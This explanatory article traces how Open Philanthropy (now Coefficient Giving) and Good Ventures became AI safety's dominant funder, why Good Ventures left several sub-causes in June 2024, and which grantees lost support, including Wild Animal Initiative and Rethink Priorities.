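# From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving: Good Ventures' 2024 exits, the move to many donors, and the concentration of AI safety funding

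## How AI safety came to depend on one foundation

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American organisation that researches charitable causes and recommends grants for wealthy donors to fund. For most of its history, nearly all the money for those grants came from a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. The couple's giving pays for malaria prevention, vaccine research and farm animal welfare, among other causes. Since 2015 it has also funded AI safety, which is work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder in that field for a decade.

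The arrangement began to change in June 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding a few parts of its larger programmes. Open Philanthropy then began working for other donors on a large scale, and later changed its name to Coefficient Giving. How far this could reduce AI safety's reliance on a single fortune depends partly on how that reliance arose.

### From GiveWell Labs to an independent organisation

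Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence and recommend them to donors of any size. GiveWell met Tuna and Moskovitz in 2011. Good Ventures was then new, and the couple aimed to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*).

In the same year, GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any kind of giving, with Good Ventures as its partner. *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) explained that GiveWell served many individual donors, while Labs served a few very rich ones. Labs looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and accepted more debatable judgement calls than GiveWell did.

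The partners renamed Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. According to Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project*, it was then only a brand with a logo and a website, and its staff still worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

The project became an independent limited liability company on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky said this gave it more flexibility, because a company could put staff time into investments in businesses, or into groups that lobby, more easily than a private foundation could. The company employed the staff and made no grants itself. Its first board members were Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who later became chief executive. The donors therefore helped to govern the organisation that advised them, and they still do. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a board member.

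The project made its first AI grants before it became independent. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that the project named AI as a priority among global catastrophic risks in March 2015. In August it awarded $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had invited research proposals on making AI "robust and beneficial". According to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* page, the call for proposals was part of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk was funding, and the institute already planned to hand out about $6 million, so the partnership was the junior contributor in its first year in the field.

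### How a grant reached its recipient

Suppose that an American nonprofit wanted money for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Grantmaking Process* describes the route, which ran roughly as follows.

1. A programme officer, the staff member responsible for a field, identified the nonprofit. There was usually no standard application form. The two sides began with a call or meeting of about an hour, then worked out activities, a budget and likely difficulties. This investigation typically took one to three months and cost the nonprofit between two and ten hours.
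2. The officer wrote up the case for senior colleagues. They discussed it and decided whether to give "conditional approval", often within two weeks.
3. Open Philanthropy's grants team collected the paperwork and formally recommended the grant to an outside funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation.
4. The partner made its legal checks, took the formal decision and paid. In 2024 half of American nonprofits had their money within 22 days of reaching this stage. For universities outside the United States the median was 76 days.
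5. The officer checked on progress, commonly every six months, and opened a new investigation if the grant came up for renewal.

From mid-2015, most grants came from a donor-advised fund rather than directly from Good Ventures, as Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which legally controls the money and takes advice on where to send it. The wealth still came from the same source, and Open Philanthropy continued to describe Tuna and Moskovitz as its primary funders.

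Most of the judgement happened in the first two steps. Helen Toner, who managed the grant process, described a rule from 2017 that gave programme officers a good deal of freedom. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40 per cent could go to grants that senior staff could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 per cent was at the officer's discretion, apart from some basic checks. In a small field, one officer's opinion could largely decide whether a nonprofit received a grant.

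The final step almost never stopped a grant. Over 98 per cent of the about 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016 went ahead. *Grantmaking Process*, Coefficient Giving's current version of the guide, puts the historical figure above 99.5 per cent, and most of the exceptions were grants that the recipient asked to cancel or postpone.

That is weak evidence of how much power the donors had. Staff had no reason to spend three months on a grant they expected Tuna and Moskovitz to dislike, so such grants never enter the statistics. The couple's involvement also varied. Berger recalled in Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 that in the earliest days, approval consisted of an email to Tuna. Staff later decided much more on their own, but by 2024 the couple were again giving their views on some decisions. Berger wrote in the same review that the staff "do not ultimately control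 the distribution of Cari and Dustin's personal resources".

Good Ventures could hardly have run the programmes alone, because it had no full-time staff and relied on Open Philanthropy for nearly all its grantmaking expertise. In 2023 Good Ventures paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, including those to GiveWell's charities, and about $4 million of grants in other areas.

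### The plan to spend the fortune

Tuna and Moskovitz planned to give away nearly all of their wealth while they were alive, rather than leave behind a foundation that lives off its investments for ever. Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later*, from 2015, set a budget for doing so. Grants would start at up to 5 per cent of the available capital each year and rise as the staff became able to find and judge more opportunities.

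The starting budget was 5 per cent of the fortune because American law requires private foundations to pay out at least that share, and because the couple might expect to earn about as much on their investments after inflation. A donor who earns 5 per cent a year and gives 5 per cent keeps the fortune intact, so that budget could never exhaust it. At the same rate of return, emptying the fortune over thirty years requires giving about 6.5 per cent of the starting sum every year, or about 8 per cent over twenty years.

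At first the staff could not find enough to fund even at the lower rate. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, reported grantmaking well short of the 5 per cent budget, although the value of grants investigated in a year had risen from under $20 million to over $100 million. He had seen few opportunities in AI so far and said that the staff were trying to lay the groundwork for a larger field, which might one day absorb billions of dollars.

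Open Philanthropy's recommended grants continued to grow, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022. It had planned to double the 2021 figure within a year and triple it by 2025, but changed the plan because the stock market fell. In June 2024, Good Ventures still described its recent growth as work towards a "spend-down" rate of giving.

Under this plan, good places to give were scarce, and a second rich donor would not have changed that. Open Philanthropy had always intended to advise many donors, but in May 2018 Karnofsky wrote that outreach beyond the primary funders was not a major priority. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation spent its first decade preparing Good Ventures to give at the pace its founders wanted, and that it began working in earnest for other donors only in 2024, apart from some earlier experiments.

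### Why catastrophic risks were the most exposed

Some causes relied on Good Ventures more than others. Open Philanthropy divided its work into two areas: global health and wellbeing, and global catastrophic risks (chiefly AI and pandemics). Berger wrote in June 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for its work on catastrophic risks.

AI safety came to depend on one foundation partly because of how Open Philanthropy chose its causes. It favoured causes that other donors neglected, so it tended to enter fields where it would be the main funder. AI safety in 2015 was an extreme case. In Coefficient Giving's copy of the 2023 review, Berger said that other grantmakers had almost entirely neglected the field at that time, and that there was still little other philanthropic money even after the surge of public interest in AI.

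Global health had other backers. GiveWell was attracting other large funders, which was one reason Open Philanthropy felt able to cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. GiveWell and Good Ventures had also tried in 2015 not to crowd out other donors. They worried that if Good Ventures filled whatever gap remained after everybody else had given, another donor's gift would only save Good Ventures money, and that donor might sensibly stop giving. Good Ventures therefore decided to cover half of the funding gap that suited individual donors, or all of the most urgent needs if those came to more.

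However, GiveWell and Good Ventures thought other donors' incentives mattered less when a project had no other likely supporters, as was the case for much of early AI safety. A safeguard that made sense for malaria charities therefore gave little protection to AI safety, which did not yet have other donors.

Meanwhile, grantmaking on catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of programme staff working on it only doubled. By then many organisations in the field had never known another funder of comparable size, with one brief exception.

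### The collapse of FTX

The exception was the Future Fund, the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It quickly became a major funder of work on catastrophic risks and supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. In November 2022 FTX collapsed and its fraud came to light. Some of the Future Fund's grantees had planned around money that never arrived or that they had to give back.

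Open Philanthropy had never taken money from FTX, so it lost nothing directly, but its forecasts had included giving by the Future Fund. Berger wrote in 2024 that staff had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, a prediction Berger called very wrong. The fund's disappearance cut their estimate of future funding for work on catastrophic risks by more than half.

Coefficient Giving's text also describes how the staff thought this affected their own grants. Where they lacked clear data, they assumed that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to total funding, so if funding halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. By that reasoning, the loss of the second large funder was a reason for the first to give more.

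Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held a great deal of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. For a time, AI safety funding was therefore exposed to Meta's share price. By March 2024, the assets had recovered about half of the loss.

Open Philanthropy opened a programme for Future Fund grantees and rescued some of them. Early in 2023 it lifted a pause on new commitments in the area. It also raised its standard for grants, partly in reaction to the loose spending of the FTX period. It still aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough grants that met the new standard. The money was welcome to organisations that had briefly had two large funders to approach, but it made them more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

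### Who was responsible?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, thought that Open Philanthropy had largely caused AI safety's dependence on one foundation. In a public discussion of the June 2024 exits, Habryka described years of work on projects to widen the funding base, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and had repeatedly discouraged the work.

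Another participant was surprised by the charge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, already wanted to give large sums, and the two projects helped Tallinn do so. It seemed natural for Tallinn to cover the costs. If Open Philanthropy had paid, the money would still have come from Good Ventures, through one more organisation.

Habryka answered that the request covered only development and running costs, not money to give away, and that Lightspeed existed to bring in donors other than Tallinn. Habryka conceded, though, that it was not crazy to think Tallinn was better placed to pay. Habryka thought the discouragement did more harm than the refusal to fund, but had picked up most of it in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy staff, which are hard for an outsider to check. The refusal is better established, though the objection about Tallinn is a reasonable motive for it.

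Moskovitz replied sympathetically, agreeing that having Good Ventures as the sole funder hindered diversification. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded Habryka, without confirming that it had, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for time and energy recently lost. FTX was part of the explanation, because its arrival had felt like the beginning of a field with several large donors. Moskovitz became preoccupied with the problem again only after FTX had gone.

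Others in the discussion spread the blame more widely. One participant regretted having argued, when money seemed plentiful, against "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It seems the dependence could grow without anyone obstructing other donors. Open Philanthropy's published priorities in 2018 already put other donors second, and for several years the people who might have objected had little reason to.

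There was also friction when a second donor appeared. In comments on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, an anonymous applicant described seeking a grant from it in late 2022 and early 2023. During the talks, the project received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the smaller of the budgets under discussion, minus $200,000. The commenter who first raised the case had accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had already promised, but withdrew that part of the criticism after learning the order of events. An Open Philanthropy staff member said that, in general, it was not good to deduct another funder's whole contribution after agreeing to a grant. A researcher who had experienced a similar deduction thought it was perfectly fair because they had no use for the extra money. The anonymous applicant could have used the additional $200,000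 and regretted not pressing the point.

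## Good Ventures' decision of June 2024 and the reasons given for it

By 2024 Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending that its founders' plan required, Berger wrote in March 2025. The early shortage of good grants had eased, but in June 2024 Good Ventures announced that its leaders had too little time and energy for everything they were funding, and that it would stop funding some of it.

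### The terms of the announcement

Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", meaning parts of its larger programmes. It set out the scope of the decision:

- The sub-causes together received less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking.
- They made up less than 10 per cent of any one focus area, and no whole programme would close.
- By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term.
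- It generally planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas it already funded.

Good Ventures had already told the grantees immediately affected. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

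Berger (2024) relayed the decision on 14 June in *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Berger illustrated the third term with research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could ever deserve moral consideration for their own sake. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this research, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

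Under the two percentages, a programme would keep most of its funding, but a small field within it could lose everything. A programme that spent $50 million a year would lose less than $5 million, which could be all the money one small field had. The percentages also covered only grants that Good Ventures was already making, so they would barely have reflected the loss of a field that staff had hoped to enter, such as digital minds.

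### How much money was at stake

The announcement contained no dollar figure, but later figures allow an estimate of the upper limit. Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. Berger said those donors provided about 15 per cent of the funds Open Philanthropy "raised or directed" that year. If $100 million was 15 per cent, the total was about $667 million and Good Ventures' share was about $567 million. Five per cent of that share is roughly $28 million a year.

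This estimate is rough because both inputs are rounded. They also may not measure quite the same thing, since money that donors promise to a pooled fund in one year may go out as grants in later years. But a more direct figure gives nearly the same answer. Open Philanthropy directed more than $640 million in 2024, according to its *Press kit*. Subtracting $100 million for other donors leaves about $540 million, which puts the ceiling at $27 million.

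The foundation's tax return points to a lower number. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile in a database for grant seekers, counts 493 grants worth $357.5 million in the 2024 return. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which reproduces data from the same return, lists $377.4 million in charitable disbursements, which can include some operating costs as well as grants.

| Measure of annual grantmaking | Amount | 5 per cent of it |
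|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' grants in 2023 | $579 million | $29 million |
| Good Ventures' share of 2024 funds, worked out from the 15 per cent | $567 million | $28 million |
| Funds directed in 2024, less $100 million from other donors | $540 million | $27 million |
| Charitable disbursements on the foundation's tax return | $377 million | $19 million |
| Grants on the foundation's tax return | $358 million | $18 million |

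The gap arises because the return covers the twelve months to June 2024 rather than a calendar year, and only one of the bodies that pay for grants. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists several others, including donor-advised funds and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a "social welfare organization" under American tax law. The higher ceiling is probably closer to what Good Ventures meant by "our annual grantmaking", because it made the announcement on a website that, according to its *Our structure and leadership*, represents the foundation, an investment company and a donor-advised fund.

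The $28 million was an upper limit on the size of the exits, not a cut in total giving. One commenter on Berger's post worried that funding was moving from animals to AI. Another replied that the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, and that money from the abandoned parts of that program would go to other work on farm animals.

Good Ventures was not short of funds either. According to ProPublica's data, the foundation received $801 million in contributions in the year to June 2024, more than twice what it paid out, and its assets grew from $5.9 billion to $7.9 billion. The exits must have involved less than 0.4 per cent of those assets.

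### The change inside grant review

Tuna and Moskovitz had almost never stopped a grant after Open Philanthropy recommended it. The new constraint applied much earlier in the process. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that could take up Good Ventures' "bandwidth", meaning its leaders' limited time, energy and attention.

Previously, a programme officer mainly had to show that a grant would do enough good for its cost. Now the officer also had to consider how much of the donors' attention it might take up. A grant that needed explaining or defending had to be better than one that did not. Good Ventures would not fund grants in the areas it had left, however cost-effective the staff thought they were.

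Some of these boundaries depended on who was involved rather than on the cause. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that Open Philanthropy could not make grants through Good Ventures to projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even if it was a small part of their work and even if there was a strong case for funding them on other grounds. The rationality community is a network of people interested in how to reason well, many of whom gather on the website LessWrong and work on AI risk. Lightcone found the exact boundaries confusing and thought they were still under discussion.

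Habryka, who runs Lightcone, called the policy "more of a blacklist" than a shift of resources towards fewer priorities. He argued that Lightcone, which works on AI safety, could still have applied if Good Ventures had only wanted to concentrate on that field. Instead, he said, the policy excluded people who shared Good Ventures' aims but had certain methods, associations or conclusions. He thought it extreme to exclude a whole community, and asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work reduced the risk from AI.

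Moskovitz did not dispute much of this. He wrote that Good Ventures had started by trying "to take a scalpel to the problem", but that his impression of a grant at the time did not predict well enough whether he would later regret it. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust the community by default, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either, so he thought "broad strokes" were necessary. Habryka accepted the explanation and would not have called the announcement a lie, but he still thought it could have made the blacklist clearer.

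One participant asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it considered most effective. Berger answered that staff had always had to put grants through a review and would now face "somewhat more constraints", which some of them would find a greater burden than others. He added that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy to weigh the benefits and drawbacks in this case.

Habryka thought this understated the change. He was confident that staff, if surveyed, would describe a huge shift and say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that "huge" was a judgement call. Moskovitz thought staff were stuck only because they had no other donors to refer the grants to. That is true, but it was little help in June 2024 to an officer with a good grant in a closed area. Nobody published a survey or a list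 of lost grants that would show how large the share was. Berger's agreement is still evidence that it was non-trivial, because as head of the organisation he had little reason to exaggerate the restriction.

The policy may also have discouraged grants outside the closed areas. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, Habryka claimed that projects had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, not just a low one, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. But Moskovitz had already accepted in the 2024 discussion, based on Habryka's account of how staff felt, that his decisions were having a chilling effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

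There was also some confusion about whether Open Philanthropy had ruled out these areas entirely or just could not use Good Ventures' money for them. An anonymous participant had heard that staff were told "we are not doing XYZ anymore", rather than that they needed to find another donor. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding such areas if a new funder wanted to work with it, and pointed out that he had twice invited other funders to get in touch. The participant said former grantees had given a different account, and wondered whether there had been a serious miscommunication.

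### Bandwidth, conviction and reputation

Good Ventures said it made the decision because its leaders had limited time and energy. It had added many new focus areas and strategies within a couple of years, and each new cause or sub-cause took significant attention from its leaders, which its earlier plans had not allowed for. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders had time for and felt "more bought in" on.

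Some readers found this unconvincing. One asked why research on digital minds should take up more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety research, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. Habryka offered two guesses about what lay behind it:

- Tuna and Moskovitz did not think the work was valuable, and Open Philanthropy did not have time to convince them.
- They had strong opinions about work that could damage their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might impose more costs on them.

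Moskovitz rejected the first guess, writing that he generally believed all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second "basically right" and added that the drawbacks affected the wider movement as well as the couple. Research on digital minds, for example, could make people think AI safety is mainly about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

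After many readers concluded that the exits were about public relations, Moskovitz took the comment back. He said he had read the words after "or" in Habryka's guess as covering more than reputation. He called "PR risk" too narrow a way to think about it, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were also at stake and all "more finite than capital". One participant replied that reputation and limited energy were quite different reasons, and that the comments had been hard to follow. That seems fair. Moskovitz's remark about digital minds is hard to read as anything but a concern about how the public sees AI safety.

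His other examples do support an explanation broader than bad publicity, which hardly figures in his reasons on insects. He was weighing the opportunity cost of funding insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. After long thought he was still not convinced, though he could imagine being convinced. He had deferred to others for years despite his lack of conviction, but the sums, though small, kept growing, and so did the number of similar small areas within farm animal welfare, until there were too many. He would have preferred somebody who felt strongly about insects to take over.

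National politics was a contrasting case. Moskovitz said he was anxious about possible retribution for the couple's political work in 2024, a "stressful side hustle" that he nevertheless believed in. The prospect of trouble was therefore not enough to make him give something up. He wrote that Good Ventures had decided where to pull back by looking for "low conviction" combined with "highest pain potential". This is the most useful single account of the decision because it explains why he could call an area valuable and still leave it, and why Good Ventures kept some controversial work while dropping work that few people outside the movement had heard of.

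Reputation alone explains the choice of areas less well. One participant observed that most of the movement's bad press in the previous year had concerned work that Good Ventures would continue to fund, while the areas it was leaving had attracted little. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be a lot of negative attention, but said he came "from the 'less is less' school of PR".

Habryka answered that there would be less positive attention too. He believed that research on unusual questions had helped to attract other donors to the field, among them Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that they would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants. He had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as it took on more areas, and thought the two were connected. The disagreement matters because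 the exits might have made AI safety either more or less attractive to other donors. Both men relied on their own impressions, and Moskovitz said he had no good way of resolving the disagreement.

### Responsibility for what the money does

One participant suggested that Moskovitz believed people should take responsibility for the consequences of what they fund, and so did not want to keep paying for things he did not endorse. Another thought his reasons were only practical, because every grant he did not endorse used up goodwill and made him explain himself. Moskovitz said that endorsement described some of his thinking but not all of it.

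Moskovitz's comments on the rationality community are the best evidence that he was acting on a principle. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if the grants did more good than harm on average. A donor who cared only about each grant's expected results would not put it that way. He also wrote that he did not want to wake up and find he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed.

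Moskovitz complained about what members of the community call decoupling, the habit of judging an idea separately from its associations and from its author's other opinions. He thought this had turned into a purity test, in which people with fringe opinions were welcome as long as they held at least one true contrarian view. Habryka denied that the community was so open. He said it would not dismiss somebody on one topic because of a shunned opinion on another, but it was extremely selective about whom it came to respect. Another participant thought LessWrong was no edgier than the effective altruists' own site.

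One participant asked why Good Ventures, which had no staff, could not hand this burden to its advisers, as it had handed over almost everything else, and suggested two answers. The first was that outsiders did not distinguish between the adviser and the donor, so criticism reached the donor anyway. The second was that Open Philanthropy may have concentrated on finding the best individual grants, without taking enough responsibility for how its money was shaping a field. The participant presented these answers as speculation, but the first closely matches what Moskovitz said about his own experience.

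The timing is less clear than the June announcement suggests. Habryka said on the podcast that Moskovitz became more concerned with reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. Open Philanthropy had begun to narrow its funding by then. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the parts of Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and new projects. The grant page does not give a reason, so it does not establish that the donors' reputation was behind the exit grant.

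On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider a few other areas case by case. This change is easier to explain if the donors' energy and conviction had mattered in the 2024 decision, since both can change within sixteen months. Concern about reputation may still have been a reason, because the public's view of digital minds could also have changed.

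### The endowment proposal

If the problem was that people blamed Tuna and Moskovitz for every grant, one remedy was to give up control. A participant proposed that Good Ventures pay a large lump sum to a legally independent organisation, which could then make whatever grants it liked. Good Ventures could tell critics that it wanted more people making decisions and that it did not control the organisation's grants.

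Moskovitz replied that he had once suggested the same thing. His team had "politely and quite correctly" told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer. He wrote that people would still hold the couple responsible for any grant that followed from their decisions, no matter who made the decisions in between.

Moskovitz gave the example of Chesa Boudin, the former San Francisco district attorney, who faced a recall vote in 2022. The campaign was contentious, and KQED's *Billionaire backed moderate political group hit with ethics fine* reports that the city's ethics commission later pursued a pro-recall group over undisclosed spending. Moskovitz said that people in the city widely reviled the couple for supporting Boudin. He said he had not voted for Boudin or in the recall, and that the only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that supported Boudin in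 later years. The couple published a statement to explain this, but it helped only a little.

The story rests on Moskovitz's own account, but it gives a reasonable basis for doubting that an endowment would offer protection. If one grant to a group with its own leaders and politics could produce that reaction, a much larger gift to a body that Good Ventures had set up would very likely produce it too. Moskovitz had learned something similar from FTX, when having a second big foundation in the field did not protect him because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

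Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still be blamed for an endowment's grants, and he disliked adding layers between a donor and a cause to hide the connection. But he argued that an endowment would give grantees somewhere else to apply and diversify the field's funding, which Moskovitz said he wanted. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said Good Ventures might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible. In the meantime, he was not willing to accept the blame for grants he did not control.

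### The missing list and the short notice

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes or organisations losing support, so participants in the June discussion had to assemble a partial list from what they had heard. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a member's post on the effective altruists' site later in 2024, pointed out that neither had published a list.

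The omission worked against the hope that other donors would step in, because small donors, larger funders and people thinking of starting an organisation all needed to know where the gaps were. Berger had named digital minds and invited interested funders to contact Open Philanthropy, but one participant asked how anybody was supposed to learn about the other gaps. Another asked whether staff would say which grants they would have recommended under the old policy, because he and other donors might want to fund them.

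Moskovitz said he was withholding details for the same reason that he wanted fewer focus areas. He said more information gave people more to attack, and he preferred to "be less legible instead". He later explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate every boundary in public and in private messages to him. One participant in the discussion replied that secrecy had drawbacks too, and that the more common criticism of Open Philanthropy in their circles was that a small group of trusted people made huge decisions without explaining them. Another wished Good Ventures would describe the risks it saw in each area so that the next donor could judge them.

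The other complaint was about how much notice grantees received. Berger had apologised to them for the "negative surprise", and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. A participant took this to mean that the transition might be too quick, and asked for the timetable. The participant argued that a funder is free to change its mind, but has often helped to create the dependence that makes its departure painful. He compared the exits to mass layoffs, for which American rules require more notice than for the dismissal of one worker, because many people will be looking for the same kind of job at once. Organisations that lose the same funder in the same month are in a similar position, and these fields had few other funders to approach.

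## The fields and organisations that lost funding

Good Ventures never published a list of what it was leaving. The evidence comes from grantees' fundraising appeals, comments by people in the affected fields, and a few later statements by Open Philanthropy. These sources describe three kinds of loss:

- An organisation had a grant, and Good Ventures did not renew it.
- Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to enter a field, and Good Ventures decided against it.
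- A field stayed partly open, but Good Ventures would accept fewer of the grants that staff wanted to recommend there.

| Field | Kind of loss | Who confirmed it | After 1 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal welfare | Existing grants | Grantees | No reopening announced |
| Invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp and insects | Existing grants | Moskovitz for insects, grantees and commenters for the rest | No reopening announced |
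| Rationality community building | Existing grants | Moskovitz and a grantee | No reopening announced |
| Moral status of digital minds | Planned field | Open Philanthropy | Open |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy work | Fewer grants accepted | Open Philanthropy | Wider range, case by case |
| Some macrostrategy and futurism | Fewer grants accepted | Open Philanthropy, but only in 2025 | Wider range, case by case |
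| Gene editing | Unclear | One commenter | Unclear |

The commenter who mentioned gene editing thought that nearly all the animal-related exits were from work on wild animals and invertebrates, and did not know whether the exit covered gene editing to benefit humans, such as by fighting malaria.

Lost grants are the easiest to document, because the organisations that lost them appealed to the public to fill the gap. Applicants rejected under stricter criteria rarely announce it, and some never learn why.

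The three grantees with published figures had together been receiving a little under $4 million a year, while all the exits combined came to at most roughly $28 million a year. Either the exits were much less than 5 per cent of Good Ventures' grantmaking, or many of those affected did not disclose their losses publicly. At least one charity preferred not to be named.

### Wild animals

Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit in the field of wild animal welfare, studies the harms that animals suffer in nature and how people might reduce them. It also pays university scientists to do this research. According to its 2024 appeal, *Wild Animal Initiative has urgent need for more funding*, Open Philanthropy was providing about $2 million a year, roughly half the nonprofit's budget.

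Open Philanthropy told Wild Animal Initiative that it would pay out the rest of an existing $6 million grant, which ran from July 2023 to June 2026, and then end its funding. The group therefore had about two years' notice, more than some participants in the June discussion had feared. Several sources also assured the group that Open Philanthropy still thought its work was effective.

The news still came at a bad time for Wild Animal Initiative. Its income from other sources had fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023, mostly because one grantmaker had postponed a decision. The group had expected its income to recover and was using its reserves to hire more staff.

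It also lost growth it had been counting on. It had thought Open Philanthropy would probably maintain or slightly raise its support, give more to New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program, and start paying for new projects, perhaps including a field trial of fertility control for city rats. Open Philanthropy had not promised any of this, so counts of cancelled grants do not include it.

Later in 2024, the Navigation Fund, a foundation backed by Jed McCaleb and launched the year before, stepped in. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, also from Wild Animal Initiative, describes the fund's non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, every regular grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. The Navigation Fund did not publish the grantees' names. According to the update, at least one charity apparently saw appearing on such a list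 as a risk to its reputation.

Wild Animal Initiative would receive about $1 million from the commitment, to replace Open Philanthropy's money for the second half of 2026. At the group's existing rate of spending, that would pay for three more months of work. Open Philanthropy's grant to the New York University programme ran only to August 2025, and the Navigation Fund planned to give the programme about $200,000 a year after that.

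The Navigation Fund had thus taken over from Open Philanthropy as a large funder of Wild Animal Initiative, which was wary of relying on it. The group knew of no other donor that could give at Open Philanthropy's scale and was interested in wild animal welfare. The Navigation Fund had not previously made wild animals a priority, and would not decide until late 2026 whether to continue its support through 2027. The group thought the support more likely than not to last through 2027, but less likely than not to last through 2028. It aimed to manage without either funder by the end of 2027.

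To get there, it expected to keep most or all of its staff and cut its grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80 per cent. Much of the loss would then fall on university scientists who may never have dealt with Good Ventures.

Small donors could not make up the difference. Wild Animal Initiative hoped to raise $240,000 by the end of 2024 from people giving $10,000 or less, which was about 12 per cent, or $26,000, more than such donors gave in 2022. Its annual loss was $2 million. The group argued for small gifts mainly on grounds of stability, because with more donors it could commit to a budget without worrying that one of them might leave.

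One critic opposed funding the group, arguing in the comments on its appeal that the cost of one employee there could launch a new charity, and that academic research was a slow and doubtful way to help animals. Others replied that most new charities fail, and that starting one in a field that had just lost its main funder would require an unusually strong candidate and interested donors. They also pointed out that charities working directly with animals depend on scientific research to know whether they are helping.

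### Shrimp and insects

The exits also covered farmed invertebrates. One reply to *Has your organisation lost funding* describes the effect on Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had recently published work on the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects. Funding for the fields that Good Ventures was leaving had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the organisation's insect research through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

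Wild Animal Initiative's update, however, lists Rethink Priorities' wild animal programme among those the exits did not affect, because Open Philanthropy had not been funding it. Most likely, Rethink Priorities lost existing support mainly for its work on invertebrates, while its wild animal work lost only a possible future donor.

Little money went to these areas, but some people thought it was unusually well spent. One participant in the June discussion suspected that stunning shrimp before slaughter was among the most cost-effective ways to help animals. They thought it had been funded only because effective altruists had once been willing to explore strange ideas, and expected the new climate to make the next such idea harder to fund.

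### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone's case is the best documented of those connected to AI safety. Lightcone runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish and discuss their work, and Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, for conferences and research programmes.

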